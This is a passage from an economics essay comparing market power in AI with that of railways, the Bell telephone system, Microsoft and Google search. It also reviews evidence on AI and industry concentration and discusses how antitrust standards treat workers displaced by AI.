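A rule can also be good policy even if its supporters want to profit from it. Zingales lists the ability to present self-interest as a noble idea as one source of a company's political power. His example is the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, which presented its growth as help for people who wanted to buy homes. More people did want to buy homes, so the idea was not simply false. Lehr and Restrepo's model gives a rough sense of what excluding rivals might cost. In their example of a $20 job, reducing the number of AI suppliers from five to two raises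 the price by about 8 per cent. Customers might accept that increase if the rule really reduced the risk of a catastrophe, but not if it only added paperwork.

The charge deserves most attention when a rule would restrict open-weight models, because they help hold down prices. Korinek and Vipra accept that releasing a model openly would stop being feasible if it posed severe risks, since nobody can recall the copies. A developer that sells a competing model should not be the one to decide whether the risks are that severe. An independent laboratory could test the open model against closed models already on sale. If the closed models gave attackers just as much help, banning the open one would protect the companies selling the closed ones more than the public.

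## How AI differs from railways, telephones, software and search

In 1887 Congress set up a commission to restrain the railways, and half a century later the same commission was limiting competition from trucks. People who worry about AI companies often compare them with the railways, the Bell telephone system, Microsoft in the 1990s or Google in search. These companies got their power from different sources, so a remedy that suited one could be useless against another.

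### Railways

A railway's market power came from its track. Laying a line between two towns was expensive, but running one more wagon along it cost little, so a second line would mostly have duplicated the first. Big cities often had several railways, but many farm towns had only one. That railway could charge a farmer more to ship grain a short distance than merchants paid for a longer journey between cities where lines competed. Railways also gave secret rebates to large customers such as Standard Oil, which helped those customers undercut smaller competitors.

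Several Midwestern states capped railway rates in the 1870s. The federal law of 1887 required reasonable rates, banned rebates and restricted charging more for a short haul than for a longer one on the same line. The commission it created had little power until 1906, when Congress let it set maximum rates. Congress also stopped railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, chiefly coal, because a railway that owned mines could favour its own coal over everyone else's.

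From 1935 the commission also regulated trucks, which had begun to compete with railways. It limited entry into trucking and often stopped trucks and railways from undercutting each other. By the 1970s several railways were bankrupt, and in 1980 Congress removed most of the rate controls. Average freight rates, adjusted for inflation, then fell substantially. This history is a serious warning to anyone who wants to regulate AI developers as utilities, because new competitors in AI have appeared within months rather than decades.

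### The Bell telephone system

Alexander Graham Bell's patents protected his company until they expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent companies then entered the business, and by 1907 they had about half of America's telephones. The Bell company responded by buying many of them and refusing to connect those that competed with it. A telephone is more valuable when it can reach more people (a network effect), so small companies were at a disadvantage however little they charged.

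Some businesses had to pay for two telephones to reach all their customers. Later, regulators accepted a single dominant system, and households had to rent their telephones from Bell. Long-distance callers paid far more than their calls cost to provide, although part of that money kept local bills down.

In 1913 Bell agreed to connect independent companies to its long-distance lines. A settlement in 1956 made it license its patents and stay out of most other businesses, including computing. The largest remedy was another settlement, under which Bell gave up its local telephone companies in 1984. They became seven regional firms. Competition brought long-distance prices down, while local bills rose. The regional firms later merged, and one of them bought their former parent and took the parent's name.

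The breakup succeeded as far as it did because local wires were an obvious bottleneck that a court could separate from the rest. The closest equivalents in AI are probably chips and the machines that make them, whose markets are far more concentrated than the market for models. But the leading makers of both owe their position largely to know-how, which a breakup would not give to competitors.

Bell's history also includes a capability harm. Connecting calls by hand was a common job for young American women until automatic switches replaced them, mostly from the 1920s onwards. Independent companies had used such switches since the 1890s, long before Bell adopted them widely, so a more competitive industry might have replaced the operators sooner, though Bell's big-city exchanges were also harder to automate.

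### Microsoft

By the late 1990s, Windows ran more than 90 per cent of personal computers. People bought Windows because most software worked on it, and programmers wrote for Windows because most people had it. Netscape's web browser threatened this loop, because programs that ran in a browser might one day work on any operating system. Microsoft responded by building its own free browser into Windows and signing contracts that kept Netscape off new computers.

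Microsoft's conduct in the browser market harmed Netscape and, less certainly, computer users, who lost whatever competition to Windows might have developed. Users did not overpay for the browser itself, because it was free.

A judge ordered Microsoft's breakup in 2000. The next year an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly but cancelled the breakup. Under the settlement, Microsoft couldn't punish computer makers for promoting rival software, and it had to publish technical details that other programs needed to work with Windows. When those terms expired in 2011, Windows still ran most personal computers, but rival browsers had taken much of the market and smartphones had made Windows less important. It is hard to know how much of this the lawsuit caused. The lawsuit may have made Microsoft more cautious about blocking Google, then a newcomer.

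### Google search and the 2026 appeal

Google handled 80 per cent of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90 per cent by 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) draws on the trial court's findings to explain how Google kept that position. A search engine uses what people type and click to improve its results, so having more users leads to better results, which attract more users and more advertising revenue. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of user data, an amount Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect.

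Google spent much of the revenue on staying the default search engine. In 2021 it paid $26.3 billion to browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers, almost four times its other search costs combined. About half of American searches went through the defaults those contracts covered. Users could switch, but few did.

Searching was free, so advertisers bore the direct cost. Google raised the price of text adverts, often by 5 to 15 per cent at a time, without considering what competitors charged. Users probably lost some quality and choice, which is harder to measure. Neeva, a start-up that could answer 60 per cent of queries from its own index, closed within four years because it couldn't get good distribution. Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022, which gave Apple a reason not to build its own search engine.

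Google replies that Apple and the browser maker Mozilla "sensibly chose" the best product, as MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports. Google's search engine was good, and the trial judge, Amit Mehta, accepted that the contracts were not the only reason it stayed dominant. But the contracts also gave Google data that improved its results and kept that data from competitors, so the quality of its search engine is weak evidence that the contracts did no harm.

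Mehta ruled against Google in August 2024 and finalised the remedies in December 2025. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying for default placement. But Google must renegotiate those contracts every year, including any for its AI app, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025). It must also give qualified competitors a one-time copy of some of its search index, share some user data, and supply them with search results and text adverts for five years. A competitor can use Google's results for up to 40 per cent of its queries in the first year, and a declining share after that. AI companies qualify if they plan to compete in search and meet security standards.

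The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google hadn't had to share any data because the committee overseeing the process had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or who counted as a competitor (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). Mehta refused to pause the data sharing during the appeal, but Google can ask for a pause again once a competitor is ready to receive the data (timeline in Law360, *UNITED STATES OF AMERICA et al v. GOOGLE LLC*).

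Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole ruling, while the Justice Department and the states want a ban on payments for default placement. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' argument that without a ban, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". The government filed its final brief on 21 October, and both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

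The appeal matters for AI assistants because phone makers could sell default placement for those too. Mehta thought such payments were more tolerable than before because AI companies can afford to bid against Google. The U.S. Department of Justice disagrees, arguing that Google could use its monopoly profits to shut out AI companies while they are still a threat. Mehta's view is reasonable for OpenAI, but a start-up with no revenue could not outbid Google, however good its assistant was.

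Breakups have become rare, and American agencies have lost all three of their recent attempts to break up major technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. The government sued Google over search in 2020, about 15 years after Google began paying Apple for exclusivity, and the case is still open six years later. The leading AI developer can change several times in that period.

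### The five cases compared

| | Railways | Bell | Microsoft | Google search | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Very high: track | Very high: wires and exchanges | High to write, almost nothing to copy | Very high: index and data centres | Very high and recurring, with real running costs too |
| Network effects | Moderate: connecting lines | Very strong | Strong, through software | Strong, through user data | Weak so far |
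| Switching costs | High in one-line towns | High | High | Low, but few people change the default | Low for chat, higher for software built on one model |
| Entry by rivals | Years to build a line | Fast once patents expired, then slow for decades | Slow, until phones bypassed the PC | Very slow | Months to follow a leader, at high cost |
| Reach | Almost anything that ships goods | Most businesses and homes | Most offices | Advertising, retail and media above all | Potentially every industry |
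| Substitution for labour | Some carters and boatmen | Its own operators | Some clerical work | Little | Potentially most kinds of work |

High fixed costs are an old problem, and so are ties between layers of a supply chain. Bell owned the company that made its equipment, and Google owned the browser that sent people to its search engine. A developer that sells models to a legal-software company and then launches its own legal software is in much the same position as a railway that owns a coal mine. In 1906 Congress responded by trying to keep railways out of the business of producing the goods they carried. A similar rule for AI is an option. It would protect independent application companies but lose any savings from having one firm develop both models and applications.

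AI's reach across industries has a precedent in the railways. Nearly every American industry depended on them by 1900, and their charges fed into the price of almost everything. Such reach raises the total cost of an overcharge without making one more likely.

Unlike telephones and search, AI has weak network effects, at least for now, and this favours competition. A farmer on an independent telephone network couldn't call Bell's customers, but someone who uses Claude loses almost nothing if a friend uses ChatGPT. DeepSeek and xAI built strong models without first winning a large share of the world's users, which no search engine managed against Google.

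Switching costs could have some of the same effect, though. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI changing how software connected to its GPT-3.5 models, which forced hundreds of applications to make costly migrations. An agent that has spent years learning how a company works would be harder to replace than a chatbot. If it could not transfer that knowledge to a competitor's agent, the customer would find switching about as hard as a Windows user did in 1998.

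Each use of AI also costs the developer money. Microsoft could give its browser to another million people for almost nothing, but a developer that gives away a million long AI jobs has to pay for the computing. This makes it more expensive to drive out a rival with a free product. The expense is less of an obstacle to Google, which has other profits, than to a developer with no other business.

The most important difference for the two harms is that AI can replace the buyer's own workers. Earlier technologies also replaced workers, but mostly in particular trades, and they created many new jobs. American railways employed about a million people in 1900. Anthropic, with a higher stock-market value than almost any company in history, has about 5,300 founders and staff. Because the railways needed so many workers, those workers had power, and a strike in 1894 stopped trains across much of the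 country. If AI could do most kinds of work, displaced people would have fewer jobs to move to and less bargaining power.

AI's ability to speed up its own development has no close precedent. Google's search engine also improved with use, but it needed customers to supply the data, so a court can order Google to share that data. A developer whose AI speeds up its research may need no customers for that research, and a court would have no equivalent data to order it to share. If faster research gives one developer a lasting lead, the four historical cases will be a poor guide, because outsiders could see what the dominant company was selling in each of them.

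### Does AI make the industries that use it more concentrated?

Large firms can spread the cost of adopting AI over more sales, and they often have more data. AI might therefore help the biggest bank or retailer extend its lead over its rivals even if the market for AI were competitive.

Some evidence suggests that this used to happen. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a draft paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, uses job adverts that asked for AI skills as a sign that a firm was adopting AI, and compares changes across nearly 90 American industries. The table shows the average difference for an industry whose share of AI job adverts grew faster by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between industries).

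| | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of sales | 8 percentage points higher | No clear difference |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman Index | 30 per cent higher | No clear difference |
| Average markup | 5 per cent higher | 4 per cent higher |

Firooz and colleagues built a model to explain why the link with concentration disappeared. In the model, a firm must pay a fixed cost before it can use AI. When AI gets cheaper, the firms that already use it, which are mostly large, cut their costs and gain market share, but smaller firms also find it worth adopting and win some of that share back.

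Suppose an industry has one firm with 40 per cent of sales and three with 20 per cent each, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,800. If the large firm adopts AI and grows to 52 per cent, leaving the others with 16 per cent each, the index rises to about 3,470. If the others then adopt AI and recover their old shares, the index returns to 2,800.

In the model, concentration peaks when about 15 per cent of firms use AI. Firooz and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which around 18 per cent of American businesses used AI in the winter of 2025–26, so they expect further adoption to reduce concentration. Concentration still rises and then falls in the model if firms can improve AI with their own data, which favours large firms.

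This is encouraging, but 18 per cent isn't far past 15. When Firooz and colleagues fitted the model to American data, it put adoption at 15.2 per cent, almost exactly at the peak. The survey also counts any firm that uses AI in any part of its business, so a plumber who drafts emails with a chatbot counts as much as an insurer that has rebuilt its claims department around AI. Small firms may take much longer to rebuild parts of their business around AI.

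In the model used by Firooz and colleagues, larger firms charge higher markups because their customers are less sensitive to price. With the values they chose, a firm of average output charges 16 per cent above its marginal cost, and a firm with three times that output charges 22 per cent above. When AI spreads because it has become cheaper, firms that use it keep part of the saving, so the average markup rises even while concentration falls. A fall in the HHI could therefore be mistaken for more competition when sellers have gained power over prices.

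However, the evidence on markups has a weakness. Firooz and colleagues measure them by comparing sales with the cost of goods sold, which leaves out much of what firms spend on research and overheads. If a firm replaces $10 million of production wages with $10 million of AI research, its measured markup rises even though its profit doesn't change.

The model also says little about a monopoly in AI itself, because it assumes many AI producers and lets new ones enter until their profits only cover the cost of entry. It does include a formula for what businesses pay for a mix of AI products:

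price of the mix = price of each product / √(number of producers)

The price falls as the number of producers grows because businesses benefit from variety. If half the producers left and the rest kept their prices the same, businesses would pay about 41 per cent more for the same benefit. Past the peak, this increase would push some small firms to give up AI and make their industries more concentrated again. Market power among AI developers could therefore spread to the industries that buy AI, whereas cheap AI would have the opposite effect.

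*Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD study of company data, separates firms that use AI from firms that develop it. Adopting non-generative AI, such as software that predicts demand, was not associated with a significant rise in market power. For generative AI, the study finds signs of opportunity for smaller firms, but also advantages for firms that already had strong capabilities. Patenting AI inventions, however, was associated with faster growth in markups, especially in information and communications technology, where firms sell AI as well as use it. Sales were also more concentrated where AI innovation was more concentrated.

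Current evidence that AI spreads concentration to its users is weak, but there is stronger evidence that developing AI goes with higher markups. Neither study establishes causation. A firm with a patented invention may charge more because its product is better, and firms with high markups can also afford more research. The finding about adoption mostly concerns older AI that could not do a whole job.

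### Would a consumer standard miss displaced workers?

Since the late 1970s, American antitrust enforcement has mostly followed the consumer welfare standard, which evaluates conduct based on whether it raises prices or reduces quality or output for customers. Chapman explains in *Antitrust in the Age of AI* that this standard allows concentration that comes from greater efficiency. It works best for harms to consumers that economists can measure, and is less suited to political harms or harms to workers.

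The $30 task shows what different standards would count.

| Standard | What it counts | AI sold at cost | AI sold by a monopolist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer welfare | The buyer | +$27 | +$15 |
| Total welfare | Buyer, owner and worker | +$12 | +$12 |

A consumer welfare standard counts the $12 overcharge if the authority compares the monopolist's price with the competitive price rather than the $30 that people paid before. It doesn't count the translator's $15. A total welfare standard includes the $15, but it gives the same result in both situations because the monopolist's gain cancels out the buyer's loss.

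A standard that considers only consumers can even count a worker's loss in a company's favour. Two merging firms may argue that the merger will cut their costs and that customers will share the savings. If the savings come from replacing staff with AI, the standard counts the lower prices but not the lost wages. The standard has this bias even though American courts rarely allow a harmful merger because of such arguments.

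Chapman describes an alternative that protects competition in every market, including labour markets, which would help workers who face a powerful employer. Existing law does some of this. In 2022 an American court blocked a merger between two large publishers because it would have reduced what they paid authors. If the few agencies that hired translators merged and cut translators' pay, the translators could reasonably ask for the same protection.

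It would not help the translator in the $30 task unless a competition authority kept the AI off the market altogether, because the translator loses the same amount however many firms sell the AI.
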